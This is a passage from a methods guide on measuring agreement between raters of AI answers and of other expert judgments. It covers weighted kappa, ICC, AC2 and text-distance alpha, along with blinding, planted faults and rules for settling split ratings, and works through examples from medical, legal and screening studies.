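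Weighted kappa also depends on how much the answers vary. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give an example with three essays. One rater scores them 1, 2 and 3, the other scores them 2, 1 and 3, and kappa is 0.50. If both raters had given the last essay 4 instead of 3, kappa would have been about 0.79. The raters disagree by the same amount in both cases, but kappa is higher in the second because the wider spread of scores increases the disagreement expected by chance.

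Neither set of credits reflects what the levels mean. On the three-level harmlessness scale, the step from "possibly harmful" to "harmful" may matter more to a safety team than the step from "harmless" to "possibly harmful", yet both formulas give the two steps equal credit. A team can set its own credits before the main round, and *Weighted Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients* (Gwet, 2026) explains how to specify them in the statistics program R.

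### The intraclass correlation and averages of several raters

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the answers. One version ignores differences in the raters' general levels, and another counts them as error. For raters A and C, the estimated variation between answers is 1.17, the difference in level adds 0.50, and there is no other variation. The ICC is therefore 1.17 / 1.17 = 1.00 if level is ignored and 1.17 / (1.17 + 0.50) = 0.70 if it is counted. For raters A and B, whose levels are similar, the two versions are nearly equal.

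When the level counts, the ICC is close to quadratic weighted kappa, and the two converge as the number of answers grows. The ICC has the advantage of extending easily to more than two raters. It is also the starting point for the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average score. If r is the ICC of a single rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

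With a single-rater ICC of 0.40, six raters give 6 × 0.40 / (1 + 5 × 0.40) = 2.40 / 3.00 = 0.80. Two raters would give only 0.57 and three 0.67. The formula also explains the gap between the single-rater and three-rater figures in the study of answers about lower-back surgery.

Averaging helps because raters' individual errors tend to cancel out, but it does not remove errors they share. The higher reliability also applies only to the average. If six physicians rate each answer in the pilot but only one does in the main round, the reliability of the main ratings is still 0.40. An average can also hide one physician's warning. Harmlessness scores of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 have a mean of 4.3, although the physician who gave the 1 considered the answer dangerous.

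### AC2

AC2 extends Gwet's AC1 to graded scales. It uses the same credits as weighted kappa, but a different baseline:

AC2 baseline = [sum of credits / (k × (k − 1))] × [sum over levels of share × (1 − share)]

The first bracket uses the credits for every pair of levels, including exact matches. On a five-level scale there are 25 pairs, and their quadratic credits add up to 18.75, so this bracket is 18.75 / 20 = 0.9375. The second bracket uses the share of ratings at each level, averaged over the two raters. If only exact matches earn credit, the credits add up to k and the formula becomes AC1's baseline.

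For A and B the second bracket is 0.775, so the baseline is 0.9375 × 0.775 = 0.727. Their average credit is 0.956, so AC2 is (0.956 − 0.727) / (1 − 0.727) = 0.84. This is close to their quadratic kappa of 0.77 because the physicians used the whole scale. The two coefficients differ more when nearly all the scores are at one end.

### Two experts who nearly always gave top marks

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to divide Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and describe each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law then both scored the descriptions of the same 28 issues, taken from 20 judgments, from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Exact agreement ranged from 64.3% to 100%, and AC2 was at least 0.93 for every quality. The table shows six of the nine qualities.

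| Quality | Exact agreement | Within one | AC2 | Weighted kappa, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the issue as worded | 64.3% | 92.9% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Legal language | 89.3% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 100% | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Completeness of the summary | 85.7% | 92.9% | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Satisfaction with the facts | 82.1% | 89.3% | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | undefined |

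Piccioli and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the kappa paradox and consider AC2 the more faithful measure. For the kappa of −0.11, the published averages and agreement rates imply that one expert gave four summaries a 4 for form, the other gave a 4 to two others, and every other form score was a 5. The experts therefore disagreed on those six summaries and both gave a 5 to the remaining 22.

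We can also use these counts to check the AC2 formula. The average credit is 0.987 and the baseline is 0.179, so AC2 is 0.984, which matches the published 0.98. Two people who gave the same numbers of 4s at random would average an AC2 of 0.985.

Generality, the quality with the lowest AC2, has the second-highest kappa in the table. The published figures imply that the experts' scores differed by one point eight times and by two points twice, with the same expert scoring higher all ten times. The correlation was 0.63, well above the kappa of 0.48, as expected when raters differ partly in how generous they are. The experts could probably have removed much of this disagreement by agreeing on what deserves a 5. For the form of the summaries, their ratings shared no pattern, so they would first have needed to agree on a standard.

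#### Tossing a coin between 4 and 5

Now suppose that two raters ignore the answers and toss a coin for each one, giving 5 for heads and 4 for tails. They match half the time, for a credit of 1, and are one point apart the other half, for a credit of 0.9375. Their average credit is 0.96875. Each uses 4 and 5 equally often, so the sum of share × (1 − share) is 0.50 and the baseline is 0.9375 × 0.50 = 0.46875. The result is:

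AC2 = (0.96875 − 0.46875) / (1 − 0.46875) = 0.50 / 0.53125 = 0.94

Weighted kappa would be about 0 for these raters, but AC2 would be higher than the 0.93 that the legal experts reached on generality. Even if one rater always gave 4 and the other always gave 5, so that they never matched, AC2 would be 0.88, the lowest value possible for two raters who use only those levels.

The reason is that AC2 compares the gaps with the length of the printed scale. Levels that nobody chooses make a one-point gap look small, and the more of them there are, the higher the coin-tossers score:

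| Levels on the form | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC2 for a coin toss between the top two | 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Weighted kappa does not have this problem, because it divides the observed gaps by the expected ones, which cancels out the length of the scale.

*Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification* guards against the effect of unused grades by calculating AC2 twice. Its raters had five grades, from 0 to IV, but never used the top two. The first calculation used the full scale, as specified in advance, and the second used only the three grades that occurred. A one-grade gap earned a credit of 0.9375 in the first and 0.75 in the second. In the legal study, using only levels 4 and 5 would have lowered the AC2 for the form of the summaries from 0.98 to about 0.74.

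#### What a high AC2 does establish

There is a reasonable case for using AC2 to measure how far apart ratings are. Quarfoot and Levine simulated eight raters on a nine-level scale. They fixed how widely the other raters' scores spread around the first rater's, then changed which levels the first rater tended to use. For one narrow spread, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.43 to 0.94 depending on those levels, while AC2 stayed between 0.87 and 0.92. The steadier figure is more useful for judging how far apart raters typically are. But the simulated raters who scored at random chose evenly from all nine levels. The simulation did not include raters who choose at random between the top two levels, which is the more realistic worry when most answers are good.

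A high AC2 therefore means that the scores are close together relative to the whole scale. In the legal study, it makes the favourable averages more credible, because two experts reading separately rarely scored anything below 4, and their averages for the form of the summaries differed by only 0.07. The six split scores are a better guide for finding the weaker descriptions.

### When kappa and average distance disagree

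Researchers also use these measures to decide whether an AI judge can stand in for human experts. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) evaluated an assistant that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care on WhatsApp in India. Three maternal-health experts rated 59 of its answers, although not every expert rated every answer, and an AI judge scored the same answers. The researchers put the scores on a scale from 1 to 3 and asked whether the judge agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with one another.

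| Quality | Comparison | Weighted kappa, quadratic | Mean absolute error | Within half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | judge and experts | 0.31 | 0.29 | 81% |
| | between experts | 0.45 | 0.27 | 78% |
| Communication | judge and experts | 0.045 | 0.40 | 74% |
| | between experts | 0.14 | 0.41 | 72% |
| Localization (language and culture) | judge and experts | 0.34 | 0.26 | 87% |
| | between experts | 0.37 | 0.27 | 75% |

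Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between a rating and a reference score, here an average of expert scores. By weighted kappa, the experts agreed better with one another than with the judge on all three qualities. By mean absolute error, the judge was about as close to the experts as they were to each other, and very slightly closer on two qualities. By the share of scores within half a point, the judge did better than the experts on all three.

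Part of the explanation is that the measures capture different things. Suppose experts give 40 answers a 1 and ten answers a 2, and a judge gives all 50 a 1. The mean absolute error is only 0.2, but weighted kappa is 0 because the judge has not picked out any of the ten. When answers differ little, a judge can make small errors without being able to tell the answers apart.

Jha and colleagues also used different comparisons for kappa and distance. They calculated kappa for each pair of experts and averaged the results. For distance, they compared each expert with the average of the other experts, and the judge with the average of all the experts who had rated the answer. An average of several people's ratings is usually steadier than one person's rating, and the judge was compared with an average of more people than each expert was. The judge's figures also included the 16 answers that only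 one expert had rated, which could not be used to measure agreement between experts.

The half-point limit gave the judge a further advantage on localization. The judge's score was the average of its scores on two separate criteria, so it could be 1.5, which is within half a point of both 1 and 2. If only two experts rated an answer and gave it 1 and 2, they were a full point apart and failed the test. A fairer comparison would use only answers rated by at least two experts in both calculations, and would compare the judge and each expert in turn with the same remaining experts.

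The kappas for communication may also be low because the experts rated readability, jargon, flow and conciseness, while the judge's corresponding score averaged completeness and tone. The two could easily differ on an answer without either being wrong. The samples were also small. The localization estimates rest on pairs of experts who shared 16, 8 and 22 answers, and the pairs' separate kappas ranged from 0.09 to 0.60. The distances support the conclusion of Jha and colleagues that the judge's disagreements with the experts were typically small, but they do not show that the judge could find the incorrect answers.

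### When raters write text instead of choosing a score

Sometimes the raters themselves produce text. A team might ask two physicians to write the warning that an answer should have contained. There are then no categories or scores to compare, but Krippendorff's alpha still works if the analyst can put a number on how different any two texts are. A rule that does this is a distance function. Alpha becomes:

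alpha = 1 − (average distance between texts about the same item / average distance between texts about different items)

The average distance between texts about different items estimates the disagreement expected by chance, because the writers were not responding to the same thing. If warnings about the same answer are on average 0.4 apart and warnings about different answers are 0.6 apart, alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.33.

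Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, argue that averages discard too much information. They describe two imaginary data sets that both have an alpha of 0.33, although agreement is plainly better in the second. In the first, the distances vary widely, so many texts about the same item are as far apart as texts about different items. In the second, the distances vary so little that those between texts about the same item hardly overlap with those between texts about different items.

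They propose two measures that use all the distances:

- Sigma is the share of same-item distances that are smaller than about 95% of the different-item distances. It is 0.26 for the first imaginary data set and 0.98 for the second.
- The KS measure, named after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the cut-off that best separates the two groups. It is the share of same-item distances below that cut-off minus the share of different-item distances below it.

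Braylan and colleagues advise choosing the distance function with the highest KS value, then reporting sigma as a lower bound on how much of the agreement exceeds chance. They tried this on 2,490 English translations of 250 Japanese sentences.

| Distance function | What it compares | Alpha | KS | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | words to add, remove or replace | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
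| BLEU | shared sequences of words | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GLEU | shared sequences, adapted to single sentences | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | word meanings in context, as represented by a language model | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The translations are identical in every row, yet alpha ranges from 0.17 to 0.45. Alpha is also higher for the crude Levenshtein distance than for BLEU and GLEU, which were designed for judging translations. The KS measure puts the four functions in the order that earlier research would suggest. Sigma is easier to interpret than alpha, but it still ranges from 0.54 to 0.90, so the result depends on the choice of distance function even with the new measures. Choosing the function with the best separation will also tend to favour high agreement, so it is better to make that choice in the pilot.

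Medical warnings show why the choice of distance measure matters. "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "Take ibuprofen with warfarin" differ by two words. "Avoid anti-inflammatory painkillers while on blood thinners" shares no words with either, although it supports the first. Levenshtein distance would treat the two opposite instructions as close and the two compatible ones as far apart. A distance based on meaning should bring the compatible warnings closer together, but may still place the opposite ones near each other because they concern the same drugs. Sigma would not reveal this mistake, because all three texts are probably closer to one another than to a warning about ringworm, so physicians who gave opposite advice would still appear to agree far more than chance.

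For a few hundred texts, people can match the content instead. In the legal study, each expert first listed the issues in the 20 shared judgments without seeing the AI's version. One expert listed 47 issues and the other 37, all of which matched an issue in the longer list. The formula for category-specific agreement then gives 2 × 37 / (47 + 37) = 88%. The experts had to decide which differently worded issues were the same, but they found fewer than five of these decisions ambiguous in the whole study. A third person could compare two physicians' warnings in the same way, by matching the drugs, dangers and recommended actions.

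## Having two experts check each answer

In a paired expert check, two qualified people judge the same answer, and a rule written in advance determines what happens if they disagree. Some teams use the check to learn how reliable their ratings are, and others use it to decide which answers to keep. The experts prepare in much the same way for either use, but the number of double ratings and the rule for disagreements depend on the purpose.

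### Choosing and preparing the experts

Expertise does not guarantee reliable checking. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to judge whether individual sentences in long AI-written research reports agreed with the scientific literature. Each specialist had published research as first author in the area, had proposed the questions that the reports answered, and could choose the three of six reports they felt most confident about. They were right on only 60.8% of hidden test sentences with known verdicts. Checking one such sentence can take hours, so lack of time may explain the errors more than lack of knowledge.

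The pilot can also serve as training if the experts discuss their differences after saving their ratings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists a 30-minute session on ten practice cases and kept those cases out of the study. Teams that rate written answers should likewise keep the pilot answers out of the main study, because experts who have discussed an answer no longer judge it independently.

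### Hiding names and shuffling answers

The experts should not know who or what wrote an answer. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists reviewed mammograms already marked by a first reader, which was either another radiologist or an AI system. The reviewers were told which in half the cases. They corrected the first reader's errors at a rate of 19.1% when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. Knowing helped them here, but it would bias a comparison of doctors' answers with AI answers if raters looked harder for mistakes in one kind.

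An expert's opinion of an author can also affect how they check that author's answers. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who check one annotator's work at a time quickly decide how good that annotator is, and may then overlook errors or judge good work too harshly. Mixing answers from different authors and removing names and sign-offs reduces this risk.

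Each expert should also get the answers in a different order. If two tired raters work in the same order and accept the last fifty answers without reading them, they will agree on all fifty. For *WarBias*, Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) had annotators review Ukrainian sentences about veterans and displaced people, collected to test language models for stereotypes. In the first round, 16 annotators worked through the same spreadsheet from top to bottom, so any tiredness would have affected the same sentences for everyone. For the second round, the team built an application that varied the order.

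### When the second expert sees the first verdict

In double rating, two experts rate each answer without seeing each other's ratings. A cheaper alternative is to show the second expert the first rating and ask for corrections. This usually raises agreement, but some of the increase comes from the second expert deferring to the first.

The largest study of the difference comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 1,119,191 women. The second reader could see the first reader's decision for about two thirds of them.

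| | Decision visible | Decision hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Readers disagreed, all women | 3.37% | 3.57% |
| Readers disagreed, women whom the first reader recalled | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Women with cancer, among those finally recalled | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Women with a detected cancer, among all women | 0.86% | 0.88% |

Overall agreement was about 96.5% whether or not the second reader could see the first reader's decision, because the readers agreed not to recall most women. Seeing the decision made a difference only when the first reader had recalled the woman. For women at their first screening, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the second reader agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden, after allowing for age and for differences between readers and centres. The extra agreement did not come with more detected cancers. However, centres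 had chosen for themselves whether to hide decisions, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind. First readers had no earlier decision to see, so other differences between the centres must explain part of the pattern.

A second expert who only reviews can also leave many errors in place. In 1,760 double readings of single breasts reported by Sossavi and colleagues, the first reader was wrong 446 times. The reviewing radiologists corrected 213 of these errors (48%), but they also turned 68 of the 1,314 correct readings into errors. The study did not test how these radiologists would have done without the first reader's marks.

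But another person's reasons can be useful. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the specialists judged the sentences alone, then saw an AI system's verdicts and evidence. In the published breakdown, the specialists alone were right on 61% of the test sentences and the AI system on 73%. After seeing the system's reasons, the specialists were right on 80%. They replaced a wrong verdict with a right one for 22.4% of the sentences and a right verdict with a wrong one for 2.8%. After two more rounds with stronger AI systems, they were right on 90.9%. No comparison group reread the sentences without help, so some of the gain may have come from looking again.

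Seeing another verdict can therefore improve the final decision, but it makes the agreement rate useless as a measure of reliability. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) raises this concern about most earlier estimates of how well experts agree on the grammar of English sentences, because the experts had often started from existing labels. It is best to have both experts rate alone and to save those ratings before showing them each other's verdicts and reasons. The team can then calculate agreement from the saved ratings and use the later ones for its decisions.

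If a team has the resources only for a review, it should at least require the reviewer to act on every answer. In *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), a collection of grammatically labelled sentences by language learners, the reviewer had to either delete a mark beside each label to approve it or supply an alternative. This was meant to stop reviewers from approving labels by scrolling past them.

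### How many answers need two ratings

Two experts need to rate every answer if the check will decide which answers stay, but a random sample is enough if the team only wants to know how reliable its ratings are. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for the agreement rate when the experts agree on 90% of the sample.

| Double-rated answers | Disagreements | 95% confidence interval for agreement |
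|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 69.9–97.2% |
| 80 | 8 | 81.5–94.8% |
| 200 | 20 | 85.1–93.4% |
| 400 | 40 | 86.7–92.6% |

Twenty answers are enough to show that a rating form is confusing, but too few to distinguish good agreement from mediocre agreement. Halving the width of the confidence interval requires about four times as many answers. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues took about four minutes to rate a whole answer, so a second rating of 400 answers would take about 27 hours. Having a second expert rate 200 answers is often a sensible compromise.

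The intervals are calculated as if the answers were independent. If the 400 answers are five systems' replies to the same 80 questions, disagreements will tend to cluster on the difficult questions, and the real uncertainty will be larger. The sample should come from the whole main round, since experts may become stricter or more careless as they go. A rare category such as "harmful" needs far more double ratings than this, or a sample that deliberately includes more answers likely to fall in that category.

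### Rules for split ratings

The team should decide how to handle disagreements between the two experts before rating begins, because the rule determines which answers are kept. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are bad, and each expert, working independently, rejects 60% of the bad answers and 3% of the good ones.

| Rule | Bad answers kept, out of 100 | Good answers lost, out of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|
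| One expert decides alone | 40 | 57 |
| Two experts; discard splits | 16 | 112 |
| Two experts; a third decides splits | 35 | 5 |

Discarding splits removes the most bad answers but loses over twenty times as many good ones as using a third expert does. It suits a team building a reference collection that can easily replace the lost answers, but not a team measuring how often a system gives harmful answers. In the mostly harmless set from the pilot, each physician marked 4% of the answers harmful. If the team had discarded the 12 splits, only 2 of the remaining 188 answers, or 1.1%, would have been harmful.

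A third expert should rate the answer before seeing the other two verdicts, for the same reasons that the second expert should rate it without seeing the first. In *Universal Dependencies for Learner English*, the person who settled disagreements did not know which annotator had produced each version and could reject both. The team can also include some answers on which the first two experts agreed, so that the third does not know which answers are disputed. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, sends a random share of agreed cases to human reviewers to estimate how many errors remain among them.

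Discussion lets one expert point out something the other missed, but it can also favour whoever is more senior or more stubborn. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of science questions for testing AI systems, discarded a question if its writer and the expert reviewer could not agree. Being able to discard a question means neither expert has to give in. However, the writer has an interest in keeping the question, so two reviewers who had not written it would be more impartial.

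When an answer could cause serious harm, a team may decide that an objection from either expert is enough to flag it. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows how many false alarms such a rule can add. Among 99,013 mammogram screenings, the first radiologist recalled 2,928 women. A second radiologist, who did not know the first's decisions, recalled another 612. Of those, 82 had cancer and 530 did not, which is about 6.5 unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer found.

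The usual rule for graded scores is to average them. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged pairs of scores for long texts written by AI systems to preserve differences of opinion. An average works well for comparing systems, but it doesn't determine whether to keep a particular answer.

A team should calculate the agreement figure it publishes from the experts' original ratings, before applying any rule for handling disagreements. If it first discards every answer on which the two experts disagreed, agreement on the rest is necessarily 100%.

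### Doctors who checked other doctors' answers

Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *BANTMEDQA*, followed much of this procedure. They collected 2,000 medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted in Facebook groups, and ten general practitioners wrote reference answers averaging about 32 words. Two other doctors then rated each answer 1 if it was medically correct and sufficiently complete, and 0 if not. These two did not know who had written the answers, and each saw them in a different random order. The team kept an answer only if both doctors gave it a 1.

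Both doctors accepted 1,804 answers, they split on 192, and both rejected 4. Observed agreement was (1,804 + 4) / 2,000 = 0.904. Each of the two sets of ratings contained 95% acceptances, so the three coefficients are:

kappa = (0.904 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.011

AC1 = (0.904 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.894

PABAK = 2 × 0.904 − 1 = 0.808

Ahmed and colleagues say the skew makes kappa uninformative and report AC1 as the stable alternative. The next table compares the doctors with two imaginary raters who accept 95% of answers at random.

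| | Doctors | Random raters, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 1,804 | 1,805 |
| Split | 192 | 190 |
| Both reject | 4 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | −0.011 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.894 | 0.895 |
| PABAK | 0.808 | 0.810 |

The doctors agreed almost exactly as often as they would by chance. When one doctor rejected an answer, the other also rejected it 4% of the time, compared with 5% for answers in general. The large sample makes the agreement rate precise, with a published interval of 89.1% to 91.7%, but the doctors still did not consistently reject the same answers.

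Skew alone does not explain the low kappa. Two experts who caught 60% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 3% of good ones would have a kappa of about 0.28 if 5% of the answers were bad. The published interval for the doctors' kappa, −0.050 to 0.029, is far below that. Ahmed and colleagues do not claim high chance-corrected agreement, and they publish the full table of counts needed to make this comparison.

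The instructions may have contributed to the splits. The rating scale assigned a 0 to clinically incomplete answers, but a later sentence reserved 0 for answers that were "genuinely incorrect or nonrelevant". Two doctors could therefore both follow the instructions and still give different ratings to a correct answer with a missing detail. The doctors also spent only about a minute on each rating, so some rejections could be slips.

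The same team ran a smaller check with an even stronger skew. Two annotators judged whether 500 automatically rewritten questions had kept their original meaning. Both said yes to 490 and they split on the other 10. Kappa was −0.010, with a published interval of −0.016 to −0.004. That narrow interval overstates the precision of the result, because each annotator rejected only five questions. If they had agreed on just one rejection, kappa would have been 0.19.

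### Whether unanimity keeps bad answers out

Ahmed and colleagues keep an answer only if both doctors accept it, and they argue that this rule is conservative whatever the agreement statistic. It is conservative in that no answer stays over a doctor's objection, but it improves the collection only if the doctors reject bad answers more often than good ones.

Return to the experts who catch 60% of bad answers and wrongly reject 3% of good ones, with 5% of the answers bad. The shares of all answers that they keep are:

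good answers kept = 0.95 × 0.97² = 0.894

bad answers kept = 0.05 × 0.40² = 0.008

The two experts keep about 90% of the answers, and 0.9% of those are bad (0.008 / 0.902). Two experts who each reject 5% of answers at random also keep about 90% (0.95² = 0.9025), but they discard good and bad answers at the same rate, so 5% of what they keep is still bad.

| Experts, with 100 bad answers in 2,000 | Kept | Bad among those kept | Split | Both reject |
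|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 60% of bad answers independently | 1,804 | 16 (0.9%) | 159 | 38 |
| Reject 5% at random | 1,805 | 90 (5.0%) | 190 | 5 |
| Both miss the same 40% of bad answers | 1,828 | 40 (2.2%) | 111 | 62 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, actual counts | 1,804 | unknown | 192 | 4 |

The number of answers that both experts reject distinguishes careful rating from random rating, which the share of answers kept does not. Two careful experts would both reject about 38 answers, and two experts rating at random would both reject about 5. Only 4 answers were rejected by both doctors, which is close to the number expected from random rating.

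A collection with more joint rejections can still contain more bad answers. The experts in the third row overlook the same kinds of mistake, perhaps because they trained together. They jointly reject more answers than the independent experts, yet they keep more than twice as many bad ones. Joint rejections are evidence that experts share a standard, but that standard may miss some kinds of error.

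#### Perhaps few answers were bad

A more favourable explanation of the doctors' counts is that every answer was good and each doctor rejected 5% over small details or by mistake. The expected counts would again be 1,805, 190 and 5. The unanimous rule would then have discarded nearly 200 good answers but left no bad ones in the collection.

This is plausible because qualified doctors wrote the answers and the team had left out questions that needed a specialist. Another part of the work gives some evidence that such doctors can tell good answers from bad. Two general practitioners scored 600 AI responses on a five-level scale, with the reference answers in front of them. They gave the same score 62.5% of the time, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. But those responses ranged from nearly useless to very good, so they were much easier to tell apart than doctors' answers.

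The number of bad answers left in the collection depends on the share of bad answers that the doctors would catch, which the table of counts does not include. If they catch 60%, only four joint rejections would be unlikely with more than about 20 bad answers among the original 2,000, and at most a handful would remain. If they reject answers at random, the same counts could occur with 20, 100 or 1,000 bad answers.

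### Planting faulty answers

A team can measure this missing number by mixing in answers it knows to be faulty. The team already knows the correct verdict on these answers, unlike the likely harmful ones it adds to a pilot, so it can see how often the experts are right as well as how often they agree.

In the study by Makovska and colleagues, the annotators' agreement figures were much like the doctors'. The annotators accepted 90.5% of the items and agreed 83% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 and an AC1 of 0.80. Random raters with the same acceptance rate would average an AC1 of 0.79. But the team had planted an error in about one in ten of the second-round items, and annotators flagged it in 80% of the 109 reviews of those items, far more often than random raters would have.

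The 80% figure doesn't establish that all the ratings are reliable. The 83% agreement comes from the 16 annotators in the first round, while 34 other people took part in the second. Annotators also saw immediately in the application whether they had caught a planted error, and they earned points for catching one. This was good training, but it probably raised the detection rate. A team that wants to measure detection should save the feedback until the end.

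#### Making faults that resemble real ones

The easiest method is to insert one error into a good answer. Huang and colleagues first studied the errors AI systems had made in research reports. They then rewrote correct sentences to contain similar errors, such as a cause swapped with its effect or a missing qualification. The researchers checked every altered sentence. After the main round, they told the specialists which sentences were tests and asked them to confirm the verdicts.

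*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI systems notice flaws planted in the design of machine-learning experiments. Its method for checking those flaws also suits medical answers. Reviewers saw an original design and an altered one side by side and chose the sounder one before learning what the flaw was. They then judged the flaw valid, ambiguous or invalid. If experts who know about a fault don't consider it serious, the raters should not lose credit for missing it.

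Realistic faults are often hard to see. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers questions about databases. When asked how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical, the system counts the entries in the location column and reports 2. The true number is 213, but the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago, and nothing in the answer looks wrong. Some of the planted faults should be this hard to see, or the detection rate will be too high.

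#### How many faults to plant

If the experts catch 60% of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 39–78%. With 100 faults, it narrows to 50–69%. Twenty faults are still enough to distinguish these experts from ones who reject 5% of answers at random, who would catch about one of the 20.

The team should also count how many faults both experts miss. If each misses 40% independently, both will miss about 16%, but if they tend to miss the same faults, the figure could be as high as 40%. This rate matters most for a team that keeps only answers that both experts approve, because it estimates the share of bad answers that will pass the check.

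The test should also include good answers, to measure how often experts wrongly reject them. In the study by Huang and colleagues, about four fifths of the test sentences were faulty, so someone who called every test sentence unsupported would have been right more often than the specialists were. Reporting detection and false rejection separately avoids this problem. The test sentences also made up a quarter of all the items, which could lead experts to expect more errors than usual. With 2,000 answers to check, 100 planted faults are only about 5% of the total. The team leaves the planted faults out when it calculates ordinary agreement and removes them before it publishes the collection.

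### Checking again after the experts agree

Agreement reached after discussion is weak evidence of reliability. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared reference scores for explanations of malicious web requests. Three annotators first scored alone, and their weighted kappas ranged from 0.22 to 0.41. The range rose to 0.53 to 0.65 after the team sharpened the definitions of the score levels, and to 0.93 to 0.97 after feedback and discussion. The paper rightly presents the last range only as convergence, not as evidence of reliability.

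Instead, a fourth expert who had taken no part in the earlier rounds rechecked 200 entries. The intraclass correlation between this expert's total scores and the agreed ones was 0.854, and 92.5% of the scores were within half a point. This is much better evidence than the 0.97, provided the new expert scores each entry before seeing the agreed score. Otherwise the new expert could defer to the agreed score, as happened in breast screening.

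Feng and colleagues had the five experts who had agreed most with the others recheck all the annotations in the data they planned to release. These experts are consistent with the group, but they are also the least likely to notice an error that the whole group shares. An expert from another hospital or with different training would be a better checker.

When the final product is a collection of accepted answers, the most direct check is to draw a random sample and count the errors. *VersionRAG* (2025), a study of AI systems that answer questions about documents with several versions, did this for its reference answers. Two annotators examined 120 of them and found 2 wrong, an error rate of 1.7% (95% interval 0.5% to 5.9%). A sample of 120 from the doctors' 1,804 accepted answers would contain about one bad answer if the true error rate were 0.9%, and about six if it were 5%. A sample of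 400 would contain about 4 or 20, which are much easier to tell apart. The new checkers should also get some answers with planted faults, because finding no errors in the sample is reassuring only if they can recognise one.

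## Finding out why raters disagree

Two physicians can disagree about an answer because one skimmed it, because the instructions allowed two readings, or because they differ on what good advice is. All three disagreements look the same in a table of ratings, but more training would fix only some of them. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite project managers who treated all low-agreement ratings as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Harvey and colleagues argue that disagreement on that scale more likely comes from vague instructions or items that contain too little information.

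The table lists the main causes, with examples from the rating of medical answers. Several can be present at once.

| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A physician reads past the sentence on ibuprofen | The same physician gives a different rating a few weeks later |
| Unclear wording | The form does not say whether a missing warning counts as harm | Mismatches pile up between two particular levels, and the written reasons cite different readings of one rule |
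| Missing information | The patient does not mention their age or other illnesses | The written reasons assume different patients |
| One rater stricter throughout | One physician scores every answer a point lower | Averages differ, but the order of the answers is similar |
| Different expertise | Only one rater knows about a drug interaction | Mismatches cluster in certain topics, and the other rater gives way when shown the fact |
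| Different standards | One physician wants every answer to recommend a doctor's visit | Both repeat their own ratings and keep to them after reading each other's reasons |

### Asking the same person twice

Suppose two physicians would always give the same yes-or-no rating after a careful reading, but each slips independently on 10% of answers. If they rated the answers again, each would repeat their own rating on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, and the two would also agree with each other on 82%. If they agree with each other clearly less often than with themselves, they must differ in some more lasting way than occasional slips.

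The size of that lasting difference is easy to estimate. Say the physicians match on only 70% of answers, and let d be the share on which their careful verdicts differ. Then:

0.82 × (1 − d) + 0.18 × d = 0.70

This gives d = 0.12 / 0.64, or about 19%. Even without slips, the physicians would agree on only about 81% of answers.

In some fields, raters agree with themselves about as often as they agree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Another study cited in the paper found that pathologists agreed with other pathologists on atypia 48% of the time. Inconsistency this large can explain why pathologists disagree with each other, without assuming that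 they follow different schools of thought.

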